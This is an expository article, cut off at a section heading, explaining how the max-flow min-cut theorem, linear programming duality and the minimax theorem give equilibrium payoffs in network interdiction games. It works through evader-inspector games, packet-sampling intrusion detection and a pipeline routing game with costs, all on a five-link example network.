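# How the max-flow min-cut theorem determines equilibrium payoffs in network attack-and-defence games

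## Flows, cuts and zero-sum games

Network attack-and-defence games are models from game theory and operations research in which two opponents compete on a network of roads, pipes or data links. One player sends goods, traffic or a hidden traveller from an origin to a destination, and the other blocks or inspects links along the way. Neither sees the opponent's choice in advance, so both have reason to be unpredictable. Researchers usually study equilibria, which are pairs of plans (often random ones) from which neither player gains by departing alone. Even a modest network allows an enormous number of plans, but in the simplest of these games the equilibrium payoffs can be computed from one number, the smallest total capacity of any set of links that separates the origin from the destination. Richer versions add transport costs to the calculation. All of them rely on the max-flow min-cut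 theorem, a result from the 1950s about how much a network can carry.

The router chooses a route or a flow, and the interdictor chooses links to block or inspect. Either player may be the wrongdoer. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (Dahan, Amin and Jaillet, 2018) gives two interpretations of the same game. In one, the router is a pipeline operator moving oil or gas, and the interdictor is an attacker who damages pipes. In the other, the routers are smugglers moving illegal goods, and the interdictor is a security agency that sends out patrols.

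The word "defender" refers to different players in different papers. The defender is the router in Dahan and Amin's *Security Games in Network Flow Problems* (2016), but the interdictor in Jain, Conitzer and Tambe's *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*, where a police force puts checkpoints on roads while an adversary picks a path. Anyone who applies a result about "the defender's payoff" from one paper to the other will therefore assign it to the wrong player.

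### A network with five links

A directed network consists of nodes and one-way links between them. Each link has a capacity, which is the largest amount that can travel along it per unit of time. In many games, each link also has a transport cost for each unit it carries. The network below has an origin s, a destination t and two intermediate nodes, a and b.

| Link | Capacity | Transport cost per unit |
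|---|---|---|
| s→a | 3 | 1 |
| s→b | 3 | 1 |
| a→b | 1 | 1 |
| a→t | 1 | 2 |
| b→t | 2 | 2 |

A flow assigns each link an amount no greater than the link's capacity. At each intermediate node, a or b, the amount entering must equal the amount leaving. The value of the flow is the amount that gets from s to t. One can also describe a flow by its path flows, the amounts that travel along each complete path from s to t. The paths here are s-a-t, s-b-t and s-a-b-t. If 1 unit takes s-a-t and another takes s-a-b-t, the link s→a carries 2. The two descriptions agree except for loops, in which goods circle without reaching t. A router who pays for transport has no reason to send goods around a loop.

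A cut is a set of links whose removal leaves no path from s to t, and its capacity is the sum of its links' capacities. *Network flows* (Goemans, 2013) describes cuts in terms of groups of nodes. For any group S that contains s but not t, the links that lead out of S form a cut. To find a cut of minimum capacity, it is enough to check cuts of this kind. Given any cut, let S be the set of nodes that s can still reach after the cut is removed. The cut must include every link out of S, so those links alone form a cut with no greater capacity. A network with two intermediate nodes has four possible groups.

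| Group S | Links out of S | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| {s} | s→a, s→b | 6 |
| {s, a} | s→b, a→b, a→t | 5 |
| {s, b} | s→a, b→t | 5 |
| {s, a, b} | a→t, b→t | 3 |

The link a→b leads into the group {s, b}, so it adds nothing to the third row. Any other cut contains one of these four plus at least one more link, and every link has positive capacity. The only minimum cut is therefore {a→t, b→t}, with capacity 3.

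The largest flow value in a network, written Fmax, equals the capacity of a minimum cut. This is the max-flow min-cut theorem, which Ford and Fulkerson (1956) proved in *Maximal Flow Through a Network* in answer to a question from T. Harris about the greatest steady traffic that a rail network can carry between two cities. Schrijver (2012) writes in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* that a formerly secret report of 1955 shows that Harris and the retired general F. S. Ross actually wanted the minimum cut, as a way to interdict the Soviet railways from the air.

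### Why the largest flow equals the smallest cut

Half of the theorem takes a few lines. Fix any flow, with value F, and any group S that contains s but not t. For each node in S, subtract what flows in from what flows out, and add up the differences. Every intermediate node contributes zero and s contributes F, so the total is F. A link with both ends inside S enters the sum twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is

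F = (flow out of S) − (flow into S).

The first term cannot exceed the capacity of the links out of S, and the second cannot be negative, so F is at most the capacity of the cut. This bound holds for every flow and every cut. If a flow's value equals a cut's capacity, the flow is therefore maximum and the cut is minimum, because a larger flow or a smaller cut would violate the bound. In the example, sending 1 unit along s-a-t and 2 units along s-b-t gives a flow of value 3. The cut {a→t, b→t} also has capacity 3, so Fmax is 3.

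It is harder to prove that a matching flow and cut always exist. Ford and Fulkerson (1957), in *A Simple Algorithm for Finding Maximal Network Flows*, gave a procedure that constructs such a pair, the ancestor of the augmenting-path algorithm in today's textbooks. The procedure starts from any flow, such as zero flow, and looks for a route from s to t along which the flow can grow. Each step of the route either follows a link with spare capacity or runs backwards along a link that already carries flow, which reroutes part of that flow. The procedure sends as much additional flow along the route as the tightest step allows, then searches for another route.

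The backward steps correct bad early choices. Suppose that s→a had capacity 1 instead of 3, and that the first two pushes sent 1 unit along s-a-b-t and 1 unit along s-b-t. Now s→a and b→t are full, so no ordinary path is open, although only 2 units arrive. The procedure then goes from s to b, backwards along a→b, and on from a to t. The unit that went from a to b now goes straight from a to t, the new unit takes its place on b→t, and 3 units arrive.

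When no such route remains, let S be the set of nodes that s can still reach by forward and backward steps. The destination lies outside S. Every link out of S is full and every link into S is empty, since otherwise S would include the node at the link's other end. In the equation above, the flow out of S therefore equals the capacity of the cut, and the flow into S is zero. The flow and the cut then have the same size, as the theorem requires.

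If all capacities are whole numbers, each push adds at least 1 unit, so the procedure stops, and the final flow on every link is a whole number. Goemans warns that if capacities are irrational, an unlucky choice of routes can make the procedure run forever, with the flow's value approaching a limit below the maximum.

The theorem still holds, because Ford and Fulkerson's original proof uses an averaging argument rather than a procedure. If some path from s to t had no link that is full in every maximum flow, then each link on the path would have room in at least one maximum flow. Averaging these flows, one for each link, would give another maximum flow with room along the whole path. The router could then send more, which is a contradiction. Every path therefore contains a link that is full in every maximum flow, and Ford and Fulkerson extracted a minimum cut from among these links.

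The max-flow min-cut theorem also holds for networks with two-way links, nodes with their own capacities, or several origins and destinations, provided in the last case that goods from any origin may go to any destination. When every capacity is 1, it gives Menger's theorem: the largest number of paths from s to t that share no link equals the smallest number of links whose removal separates s from t. The max-flow min-cut theorem fails when each origin must supply its own destination. The 1956 paper gives a counterexample in which the minimum-capacity set of links that blocks all the required routes has capacity 4, but no flow exceeds 3.

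Many flows can attain the maximum, and they need not cost the same. Every maximum flow in the example fills both a→t and b→t. Let x, somewhere between 0 and 1, be the amount on s-a-b-t. Then s-a-t carries 1 and s-b-t carries 2 − x. A unit costs 3 on s-a-t, 3 on s-b-t and 4 on s-a-b-t, so the total is

3 + 3(2 − x) + 4x = 9 + x.

The minimum-cost maximum flow has x = 0 and sends 1 unit along s-a-t and 2 along s-b-t, at a cost of 9. Dahan and Amin call this minimum cost Tmin, and they write alpha for the cost of transporting one unit along the cheapest path, which is 3 here. Tmin equals alpha times Fmax in this network because the flow uses only the cheapest paths. In other networks, a maximum flow may have to send some units along more expensive paths, and then Tmin is larger than alpha times Fmax.

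### Two linear programs

The equality of flow and cut is an instance of a more general fact about linear programs, which are problems of maximising or minimising a weighted sum under constraints that are themselves weighted sums. Oveis Gharan (2016), in *Maximum Flow and Minimum Cut*, writes the flow problem with one variable for each path. Let f1, f2 and f3 be the amounts on s-a-t, s-b-t and s-a-b-t. The task is to maximise f1 + f2 + f3, where no amount is negative and

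- f1 + f3 ≤ 3 (link s→a)
- f2 ≤ 3 (link s→b)
- f3 ≤ 1 (link a→b)
- f1 ≤ 1 (link a→t)
- f2 + f3 ≤ 2 (link b→t).

The last two lines add up to f1 + f2 + f3 ≤ 3, which proves that no flow exceeds 3. Duality turns this trick into a method. Give each constraint a multiplier that is zero or positive, and add up the multiplied constraints. If every variable appears in the sum with a weight of at least 1, the right-hand side is an upper bound on the flow. The search for the lowest such bound is a linear program too, the dual of the first. With one multiplier y for each link, it asks for the minimum of

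3y(sa) + 3y(sb) + y(ab) + y(at) + 2y(bt),

where no multiplier is negative and

- y(sa) + y(at) ≥ 1 (path s-a-t)
- y(sb) + y(bt) ≥ 1 (path s-b-t)
- y(sa) + y(ab) + y(bt) ≥ 1 (path s-a-b-t).

In other networks too, the flow program has a variable for each path and a constraint for each link, and the dual has a variable for each link and a constraint for each path. By construction, no feasible value of the flow program exceeds a feasible value of the dual. This is weak duality, and it implies the easy half of the max-flow min-cut theorem, that no flow exceeds the capacity of any cut. The duality theorem of linear programming adds that the two optimal values are equal if both programs have feasible solutions. Dantzig and Fulkerson (1955) derived the max-flow min-cut theorem from this result in *On the Max Flow Min Cut Theorem of Networks*, and Vazirani (2003) presents it as a special case in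 *Introduction to LP-Duality*.

If every multiplier in the dual program is 0 or 1, the links with multiplier 1 form a cut, since each path from s to t must contain at least one of them. The dual also allows fractional multipliers, but Oveis Gharan uses a random draw to prove that they cannot give a lower objective value than the minimum cut. The proof treats each multiplier as the length of its link, so every path from s to t has length at least 1. It then draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and lets S contain the nodes within distance r of s. A link leads out of S with a probability no greater than its length. The expected capacity of the resulting cut is therefore at most the objective value of the fractional solution, so at least one cut that the draw can produce has a capacity no greater than that value.

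For example, suppose the multipliers are 1/2 on s→a, s→b, a→t and b→t, and 0 on a→b. The capacities weighted by these multipliers sum to 4.5. Both a and b are at distance 1/2 from s, so a draw below 1/2 gives the group {s}, with capacity 6, and a draw above 1/2 gives {s, a, b}, with capacity 3. The average capacity is 4.5, and the smaller cut is below it.

Duality also links the details of the two solutions through a pair of rules called complementary slackness. If a flow and a set of multipliers are both optimal, their values are equal, so every inequality in the chain between them holds with equality. A link with a positive multiplier must therefore be full, and the multipliers along any path that carries flow must add up to exactly 1. Conversely, a feasible flow and feasible multipliers that obey both rules are optimal. Vazirani derives from these rules that a maximum flow fills every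 link of a minimum cut and leaves empty any link that leads back across it.

In the example, every maximum flow puts at most 2 units on each of s→a and s→b, which have capacity 3, and the minimum-cost maximum flow leaves a→b unused. By these rules, all three links have a multiplier of zero in any optimal solution of the dual. The path constraints then force the multipliers of a→t and b→t to be 1, so the cut {a→t, b→t} is the only optimal solution, even when multipliers can be fractional.

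### The minimax theorem

A two-player zero-sum game is a table of numbers. One player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time, and the column player pays the row player the number in that cell. A single row or column is a pure strategy, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Von Stengel (2022) explains in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* that the opponent may know the probabilities but not which strategy is drawn. In a network game, the router's pure strategies are routes or flows, and the interdictor's are sets of links. The five links in the example already allow 32 such sets.

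A router must take a north road or a south road, and an interdictor can watch one of them. A router caught on the north road pays the interdictor a fine of 2, and one caught on the south road pays 1. Neither side has a safe fixed choice. For example, if the interdictor always watches the north road, the router can avoid the fine by always going south. If the interdictor instead watches the north road with probability 1/3 and the south road with probability 2/3, the expected fine is 2/3 on either road. If the router chooses between the roads with the same probabilities, the expected fine is 2/3 whichever road the interdictor watches. The interdictor can therefore guarantee an expected income of at least 2/3, and the router can guarantee an expected loss of at most 2/3, so the value of the game is 2/3.

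The two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can raise their own expected payoff by changing strategy alone. More generally, von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that in every zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest limit the other can put on their expected loss. In every Nash equilibrium of such a game, the first player's expected payoff and the second player's expected loss both equal this value.

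The proof from linear programming begins with the observation that, against a known mixed strategy, some pure strategy is always among the best replies, because an average of payoffs cannot beat the largest of them. The router therefore needs to consider only the interdictor's two pure strategies. With x(N) and x(S) as the probabilities of going north and south, the router's problem is to minimise v under the constraints

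2x(N) ≤ v, x(S) ≤ v, x(N) + x(S) = 1,

with neither probability negative. The interdictor, who watches the roads with probabilities y(N) and y(S), maximises u under the constraints

2y(N) ≥ u, y(S) ≥ u, y(N) + y(S) = 1.

Each of these programs is the dual of the other, and both have feasible solutions, so the best u equals the best v. The same steps work for a table of any size. Linear programming duality therefore implies both that the maximum flow equals the minimum cut and that the two players of a zero-sum game can guarantee the same value.

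Deriving linear programming duality from the minimax theorem is subtler than the reverse. When George Dantzig described linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann replied with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to the minimax theorem. Dantzig published a derivation of duality from minimax in 1951, but it needs an extra assumption about the solution of the game. Von Stengel shows that this assumption is so strong that it yields duality almost directly, so there is no point in going through the game. Ilan Adler fixed the proof in 2013, and von Stengel gives a more direct fix. The analysis of network games uses only the undisputed derivation of minimax from duality.

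A change of variables turns the router's program into a maximum flow problem. When v is positive, dividing both probabilities by v gives new variables X(N) and X(S), which add up to 1/v. Minimising v therefore means maximising X(N) + X(S), subject to 2X(N) ≤ 1 and X(S) ≤ 1. These constraints describe two parallel links with capacities 1/2 and 1. The maximum flow is 3/2, and the value of the game is its reciprocal, 2/3.

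## One hidden route against one checkpoint

The game with the north and south roads generalizes to any network. An evader picks one path from s to t, and an inspector picks one link for a checkpoint. If the link lies on the path, the inspector has a chance of catching the evader. Otherwise the evader gets through. In this game, the router is the wrongdoer and the interdictor is the defender. The inspector tries to maximize the probability of detection and the evader tries to minimize it, so the game is zero-sum and its value is a probability.

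Washburn and Wood (1995) analysed this game in *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, with drug smuggling in mind. Their interdictor is a simplified version of the US and allied forces that try to stop drugs and precursor chemicals on the rivers, roads and air routes of Latin America and the Caribbean. Network flows make it unnecessary to write out the table of payoffs, which would have to list every path and can be impossibly large. A chain of 30 stages with two parallel links at each stage has only 60 links but more than a billion paths.

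### Checkpoints that never miss

Suppose a checkpoint always detects an evader who passes it. Let k be the smallest number of links in any cut, regardless of their capacities. The value of the game is then 1/k.

The inspector can guarantee a detection probability of at least 1/k by choosing a smallest cut and placing the checkpoint on each of its links with probability 1/k. This works because every path from s to t contains at least one link of the cut.

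By Menger's theorem, the network has k paths from s to t that share no link, and the evader can take each of them with probability 1/k. Any given link lies on at most one of these paths, so the checkpoint catches the evader with probability at most 1/k wherever it stands. The other player can guarantee a probability of at least 1/k, so the value of the game is 1/k. *Adversary Games in Secure/Reliable Network Routing* (Calinescu, Kapoor and colleagues, 2012) presents this pair of strategies as an algorithm. It needs only a minimum cut and a set of disjoint paths, which computers can find quickly even in large networks.

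In the five-link network, no single link separates s from t, but three pairs of links do, so k is 2 and the value is 1/2. The evader chooses between s-a-t and s-b-t with equal probability. The inspector can use any of the three cuts {s→a, s→b}, {a→t, b→t} or {s→a, b→t}, checking one of its two links with equal probability. The path s-a-b-t contains both links of the last cut, so an evader who takes it is certain to be caught if the inspector uses that cut. No optimal strategy for the evader therefore uses s-a-b-t, so the link a→b makes the evader no safer.

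### Checkpoints that sometimes miss

In Washburn and Wood's game, an inspector at link e detects a passing evader with probability q(e), which might be high at a bridge and low on a forest track. The value of the game is 1/F, where F is the maximum flow from s to t when each link e has capacity 1/q(e).

These capacities come from the evader's side of the problem. Let Y(e) be the probability that the evader's path uses link e. A checkpoint at e then succeeds with probability q(e)Y(e). An evader who wants to keep detection at or below some level v must therefore satisfy

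Y(e) ≤ v/q(e) for every link e.

Because the evader makes exactly one trip, the probabilities Y(e) form a flow of value 1 from s to t. Dividing them by v gives a flow of value 1/v that respects the capacities 1/q(e). Such a flow exists only if 1/v is at most F, so the lowest v the evader can achieve is 1/F. This is the same change of variables as in the two-road game.

The inspector takes a minimum cut under these capacities and inspects each link e in it with probability 1/(q(e)F). These probabilities add up to 1 because the capacities of the cut add up to F. Every path includes at least one link of the cut, so the probability of detection is at least q(e) × 1/(q(e)F) = 1/F. When every checkpoint is perfect, all capacities are 1 and F equals k. A link on which detection is impossible has unlimited capacity, and the value is zero if some path consists entirely of such links.

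Suppose the detection probabilities on the five links, in the order of the table below, are 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1 and 1/2. Their reciprocals are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 2, which are the network's original capacities. The maximum flow is therefore 3, the minimum cut is {a→t, b→t}, and the value is 1/3. The evader can take s-a-t with probability 1/3 and s-b-t with probability 2/3.

| Link | Detection probability q | Capacity 1/q | Chance that the inspector is there | Chance that the evader passes | Detection if the inspector always stands there |
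|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s→a | 1/3 | 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| s→b | 1/3 | 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| a→b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a→t | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| b→t | 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The inspector goes to b→t twice as often as to a→t because a checkpoint on b→t is only half as reliable. If the inspector visited both equally often, the chance of detection on s-b-t would fall to 1/4, and the evader would always take that route.

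The calculation also shows which detection upgrades are worth buying. If a better scanner raises the detection probability on b→t to 1, that link's capacity falls to 1, the maximum flow falls to 2, and the value rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Installing the same scanner on only s→a or only s→b leaves the value at 1/3, because the minimum cut still has capacity 3. Installing scanners on both links reduces the capacity of the cut {s→a, s→b} to 2 and again raises the value to 1/2, an improvement that a defender who assesses upgrades one at a time would miss.

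If a maximum flow has no loops, the evader can choose a route one link at a time instead of drawing a complete path in advance. At each node, the evader picks an outgoing link with probability proportional to its flow, a method that Calinescu and colleagues describe for forwarding packets. One maximum flow in the example sends 1 unit along each of the three paths. An evader who follows it goes from s to a with probability 2/3, and from a to b or t with equal probability. Using the path s-a-b-t is now safe, although it was a mistake when all checkpoints were perfect.

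Dahan and Amin describe the game as sequential, with the evader choosing a path before the inspector picks a link, whereas Dahan and colleagues describe it as simultaneous. By the minimax theorem, the order makes no difference if the player who moves second knows only the other's probabilities, but it does matter if that player sees the actual choice. In the example, an evader who could see the checkpoint would go around it, and the probability of detection would fall from 1/3 to zero. An inspector who could see the path would choose the most reliable checkpoint on it, so the evader's best path would be s-b-t and the probability of detection would rise to 1/2.

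Washburn and Wood also solve versions with unknown origins and destinations and with several evaders or interdictors. Calinescu and colleagues extend the game with perfect detection to a router that must connect several origin-destination pairs at once, with one path for each pair. An attacker picks one link and gains 1 for every path that uses it. The router spreads the paths to minimize the expected number on the busiest link. That minimum is the value of the game, and it can still be computed in polynomial time. But the max-flow min-cut theorem does not cover this case, so the attacker can no longer rely on a cut. If each link's attack probability is treated as its length, the attacker's best probabilities maximize the total of the shortest distances between the pairs.

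### Sampling traffic on a budget

The operator of a computer network can spread inspections over several links instead of concentrating them on one. Kodialam and Lakshman (2003), in *Detecting Network Intrusion via Sampling*, study an operator who samples a portion of the packets on selected links while an intruder picks a path for a malicious packet. Sampling takes hardware and processing time, so the operator has a limited sampling budget for the whole network.

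Let f(e) be the traffic on link e in packets per second, and let p(e) be the fraction that the operator samples. Sampling link e uses p(e)f(e) of the budget, and the total may not exceed B. Let M be the maximum flow from s to t when each link's capacity equals its traffic. The probability of detection at equilibrium is B/M if B is less than M, and 1 otherwise.

The operator achieves this by sampling the fraction B/M of the traffic on every link of a minimum cut. The traffic on the cut adds up to M, so this uses the whole budget B, and the intruder's packet must cross the cut. When B reaches M, the operator examines every packet on the cut and detection is certain.

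The intruder's counterpart is to split a maximum flow into path flows and take each path with a probability equal to its share of M. The packet then uses link e with probability at most f(e)/M. The chance that the operator samples a packet at least once cannot exceed the sum of the sampling fractions along its path. Averaged over the intruder's choice of path, the probability of detection is therefore at most

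the sum over all links of p(e)f(e)/M,

which is at most B/M.

Suppose that the five links carry 3, 3, 1, 1 and 2 thousand packets per second. These amounts need not balance at a and b, because other computers may send and receive traffic there. M is 3,000. With a budget of 1,200 samples per second, the operator can examine 40 per cent of the packets on a→t and b→t, and so detects the intruder with probability 0.4. If the operator instead samples all five links at the same rate, the budget covers 12 per cent of the packets on each, and the probability of detecting an intruder who takes a two-link path is only about 0.23. If the operator samples only the two links out of s, the probability is 0.2.

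Up to the ceiling, the probability of detection rises in proportion to the budget, by 10 percentage points for each additional 300 samples per second. However, if any part of a budget below M goes to a link outside every minimum cut, the operator can no longer guarantee B/M. Some maximum flow leaves that link partly empty, and an intruder who follows this flow uses the link with probability less than f(e)/M. In the example, 1,000 samples per second on s→a cover a third of its packets, but the intruder can choose paths so that they use that link only a third of the time. These samples then add at most 1/9 to the probability of detection, while the same number on the minimum cut would add 1/3.

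Even splitting the budget between two minimum cuts can be wasteful. If two links in series each carry 1,000 packets per second and the operator can sample 500 packets per second, sampling half the packets on one link detects the intruder with probability 0.5. Sampling a quarter of the packets on each link independently lowers the probability to about 0.44, because the operator sometimes examines the same packet twice.

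The formula also depends on the intruder's freedom to choose a route. In *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks* (Vaněk, Yin and colleagues, 2012), a routing protocol fixes the path between any two computers, and the attacker chooses only where to enter and what to attack. The operator inspects packets at nodes under a budget of the same form. Because the attacker cannot spread packets over a maximum flow and the targets differ in importance, a minimum cut does not determine where to inspect. Vaněk and colleagues solve the problem approximately, with an algorithm that repeatedly adds a little inspection wherever it helps most against the attacker's current best reply.

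### When the attacker hides a whole cut

Baïou and Barahona (2016), in *Network Disconnection Games*, reverse the game. The attacker now picks a cut to block every path from s to t, and the network's owner inspects one link e. If e is in the attacker's cut, the inspection finds the attacker with probability q(e).

The value of this game depends on the length of a shortest path rather than on the maximum flow. If each link has length 1/q(e) and L is the length of the shortest path from s to t, the value is 1/L. With perfect detection, it is 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path.

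The inspector chooses a shortest path and inspects each link e on it with probability 1/(q(e)L). These probabilities add up to 1. Any cut contains at least one link e of the path, so the probability of detection is at least q(e) × 1/(q(e)L) = 1/L.

The attacker can again use the random draw from Oveis Gharan's proof, now with r between 0 and L, and block every link that leads out of the set of nodes within distance r of s. Link e belongs to this cut with probability at most its length divided by L, which is 1/(q(e)L), so an inspection at e succeeds with probability at most 1/L. Baïou and Barahona obtain both players' strategies from Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. As the algorithm moves outwards from s, it records the successive cuts and the weight each should receive.

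With the same detection probabilities as before, s→a and s→b have length 3, a→b and a→t have length 1, and b→t has length 2. The paths s-a-t, s-b-t and s-a-b-t have lengths 4, 5 and 6, so L is 4 and the value is 1/4. The inspector watches s→a with probability 3/4 and a→t with probability 1/4. Both a and b are at distance 3 from s, so the attacker blocks {s→a, s→b} with probability 3/4 and {a→t, b→t} with probability 1/4. An inspection at s→a finds the attacker with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and no other link gives a higher probability.

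The shape of a network thus affects the two kinds of hiding in opposite ways. With perfect detection and ten links in a row, an inspector always catches an evader who travels through, but has only a one-in-ten chance of finding an attacker who blocks a single link. If the ten links instead run side by side from s to t, the evader escapes nine times in ten, while the attacker must block all ten and is always found.

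A network can make both a hidden route and a hidden cut hard to detect only if it has many links. Suppose that detection is perfect, a smallest cut has k links and a shortest path has d links. Grouping the nodes by their distance from s gives d cuts that share no links, each with at least k links. A network with m links therefore satisfies kd ≤ m, so the detection probabilities, 1/k for the route and 1/d for the cut, have a product of at least 1/m. For example, if an evader in a network of 100 links can reduce the probability of detection to 1/20, an attacker who hides a cut in the same network is detected with probability at least 1/5.

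### Blocking pairs

Paths and minimal cuts can swap roles because any set of links that meets every path contains a minimal cut, and any set that meets every minimal cut contains a path. Mathematicians call each family the blocker of the other, meaning that it consists of the minimal sets that meet every member of the other.

The idea applies to any game in which a hider occupies a set of places and a searcher looks in one of them. If a set in the blocker has n places, a searcher who chooses among them at random succeeds with probability at least 1/n, since the hider must occupy at least one of them. Smaller sets in the blocker give better guarantees, so the searcher uses a smallest cut against a hidden path and a shortest path against a hidden cut.

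The searcher can sometimes do better than this. Suppose that a hider must occupy two of three rooms, and a searcher opens one door. A blocker must contain at least two rooms to meet every possible pair, so choosing at random from a smallest blocker guarantees success with probability only 1/2. Choosing at random among all three rooms succeeds with probability 2/3. This is the value of the game, because a hider who picks a pair at random is found with probability 2/3 whichever door the searcher opens.

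A linear program explains the difference. The searcher gives each place a nonnegative weight, keeping the sum of all the weights as small as possible while ensuring that every set the hider might occupy has a total weight of at least 1. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities, and the value of the game is 1 divided by the smallest sum. For the three rooms, the best weights are 1/2 each, with a sum of 3/2. These fractional weights don't correspond to any set of rooms.

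The permitted weights form a polyhedron, and if the linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner. Baïou and Barahona note that when the hider picks a cut, every corner has weight 1 on the links of a path and 0 elsewhere. When the hider picks a path, every corner has weight 1 on the links of a minimal cut and 0 elsewhere. Fulkerson called two polyhedra related in this way a blocking pair, and showed that if the corners of either one have only weights of 0 and 1, so do the corners of the other. The easy argument about shortest paths therefore gives another proof of the max-flow min-cut theorem.

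### Several sensors at once

In the games with one checkpoint, the inspector is never on two links at once, so the probability of catching the evader along a path is the sum of the probabilities of catching the evader on each link. This fails when a defender places several sensors at random. Suppose a route has two links, and the defender tosses a coin to decide whether to put perfect sensors on both links or on neither. Each link has a sensor half the time, and the evader gets through half the time. If the defender instead tosses a coin to decide which link gets a single sensor, each link still has a sensor half the time, but the evader never gets through.

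*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender with many sensors of different types, a limited budget and a limit on false alarms. Once the sensors are in place, they detect independently of one another, so the chance of passing unnoticed along a route is the product of the chances on its links. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so an attacker who can see the sensors can easily find the safest route to a target by solving a shortest-path problem. If the attacker knows only the probability of each complete sensor layout, the chances on different links may be correlated, as in the coin-toss example, and no fixed set of link lengths represents them in general. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the attacker's best reply is then NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

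Choosing the defender's best layout is NP-hard even when the attacker sees everything, the sensors are perfect and of a single type, and only their number is limited. Lin and colleagues therefore use approximate methods. On networks small enough to enumerate completely, their method for random layouts gave defender payoffs that differed from the full solutions by less than half a per cent on average, on a normalised scale.

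Other recent models let one player respond to the other's actual choice rather than to the probabilities of each choice. In *Discounted Cuts* (Drange, Fomin and colleagues, 2025), an attacker removes links and the defender then reroutes the flow. This problem is NP-complete in most of its variants on general networks. In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026), an evader sees which links the interdictor has made more costly but relies on learned and possibly mistaken estimates of the original costs. The interdictor knows both the estimates and the true costs, so it could profit by steering the evader onto a path that costs more than the evader estimates.

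## A routing game with costs on both sides

In the games with a hidden route, neither travel nor checkpoints cost anything. But a pipeline operator has to pay for transport, and an attacker needs people and equipment to damage each pipe. Dahan and Amin (2015), in *Network Flow Routing under Strategic Link Disruptions*, gave both sides a cost. They also replaced the single traveller with a flow of any feasible size and let the interdictor block any set of links at once. In their game, the router is the defender and the interdictor is the attacker.

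### The payoffs

Both players choose at the same time. The router cannot redirect goods stopped at a blocked link, so the flow on a path reaches t only if every link on the path is open. The flow that arrives is called the effective flow, and the rest is the lost flow.

Lost flow has to be counted by path rather than link. Suppose that, in the five-link network, the router sends 1 unit along each of the three paths and the interdictor blocks s→a and b→t. Each blocked link would have carried 2 units, but only 3 units are lost, not 4, because the unit on s-a-b-t would have crossed both links.

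Each unit of effective flow is worth p1 to the router, and each unit of lost flow is worth p2 to the interdictor. The router pays to transport all the flow it sends, including flow that is lost. Dahan and colleagues interpret this cost as a fee that the router pays in advance to the network's owner. Blocking a link costs the interdictor an amount equal to the link's capacity, so an attack on both a→t and b→t costs 3.

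The attack cost can be set to 1 per unit of capacity by choosing the units. If an attacker pays k for each unit of capacity and gains v from each unit of lost flow, dividing both by k gives a cost of 1 and p2 = v/k. So p2 is the value of damage to the attacker relative to its cost. The model is restrictive in requiring the cost to be proportional to capacity on every link.

Let F be the amount of flow sent, E the effective flow, T the transport cost and C the attack cost. The payoffs are

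router: p1E − T

interdictor: p2(F − E) − C.

With p1 = 5 and p2 = 2, we consider only two options for each player. The router sends nothing or sends the minimum-cost maximum flow, which puts 1 unit on s-a-t and 2 units on s-b-t at a cost of 9. The interdictor does nothing or blocks the minimum cut {a→t, b→t}. Each cell of the payoff table gives the router's payoff, then the interdictor's.

| | No attack | Minimum cut blocked |
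|---|---|---|
| Nothing sent | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
| Maximum flow sent | 6, 0 | −9, 3 |

The two payoffs in each cell add up to 0, −3, 6 and −6 across the four cells, so the game is not zero-sum. The players' interests are not even strictly opposed, because moving from the bottom left cell to the top right one lowers both payoffs, the router's from 6 to 0 and the interdictor's from 0 to −3.

### An equivalent zero-sum game

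The game nevertheless has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding an amount that depends only on the opponent's action, does not change the equilibria. A player who compares two options holds the opponent's strategy fixed, so the added amount is the same for both and cancels out.

Divide the router's payoff by p1 and add C/p2, which depends only on the interdictor's action:

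(p1E − T)/p1 + C/p2 = E − T/p1 + C/p2.

Now divide the interdictor's payoff by p2, subtract F and add T/p1. Both F and T depend only on the router's action:

(p2(F − E) − C)/p2 − F + T/p1 = −E + T/p1 − C/p2.

The two results add up to zero. If W stands for E − T/p1 + C/p2, the router is trying to maximise W and the interdictor is trying to minimise it. The algebra works for any network and any transport costs. In the example, W takes these values:

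| | No attack | Minimum cut blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing sent | 0 | 1.5 |
| Maximum flow sent | 1.2 | −0.3 |

The router's incentives are the same as in the original game, scaled down by a factor of five. If there is no attack, sending the maximum flow raises W by 1.2, compared with 6 for the original payoff. If the interdictor blocks the cut, sending lowers W by 1.8, compared with 9 for the original payoff. The interdictor's incentives are halved in the same way. The payoffs themselves do not carry over, so the value of the zero-sum game is not what either player earns in the original game.

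The equivalence makes the equilibria interchangeable. If two pairs of strategies are equilibria, the router's strategy from one pair and the interdictor's from the other also form an equilibrium. A router who knows several equilibria therefore doesn't have to guess which one the interdictor is using.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games with finitely many pure strategies, while the router can choose among infinitely many flows. This causes no difficulty because both payoffs are linear in the amounts on the paths, so only the average amount on each path matters, as Dahan and colleagues point out. For example, sending 2 units half the time and nothing otherwise gives the same expected payoffs as always sending 1. The router can therefore find an optimal average flow by linear programming, with a variable for each path, one for the guaranteed value of W, and a constraint for each link's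 capacity and each possible attack. The five-link network needs 4 variables and 37 constraints, but a network with 30 links allows more than a billion attacks. Under one further assumption, a maximum flow and a minimum cut give an equilibrium without solving this program.

### An assumption about the cheapest paths

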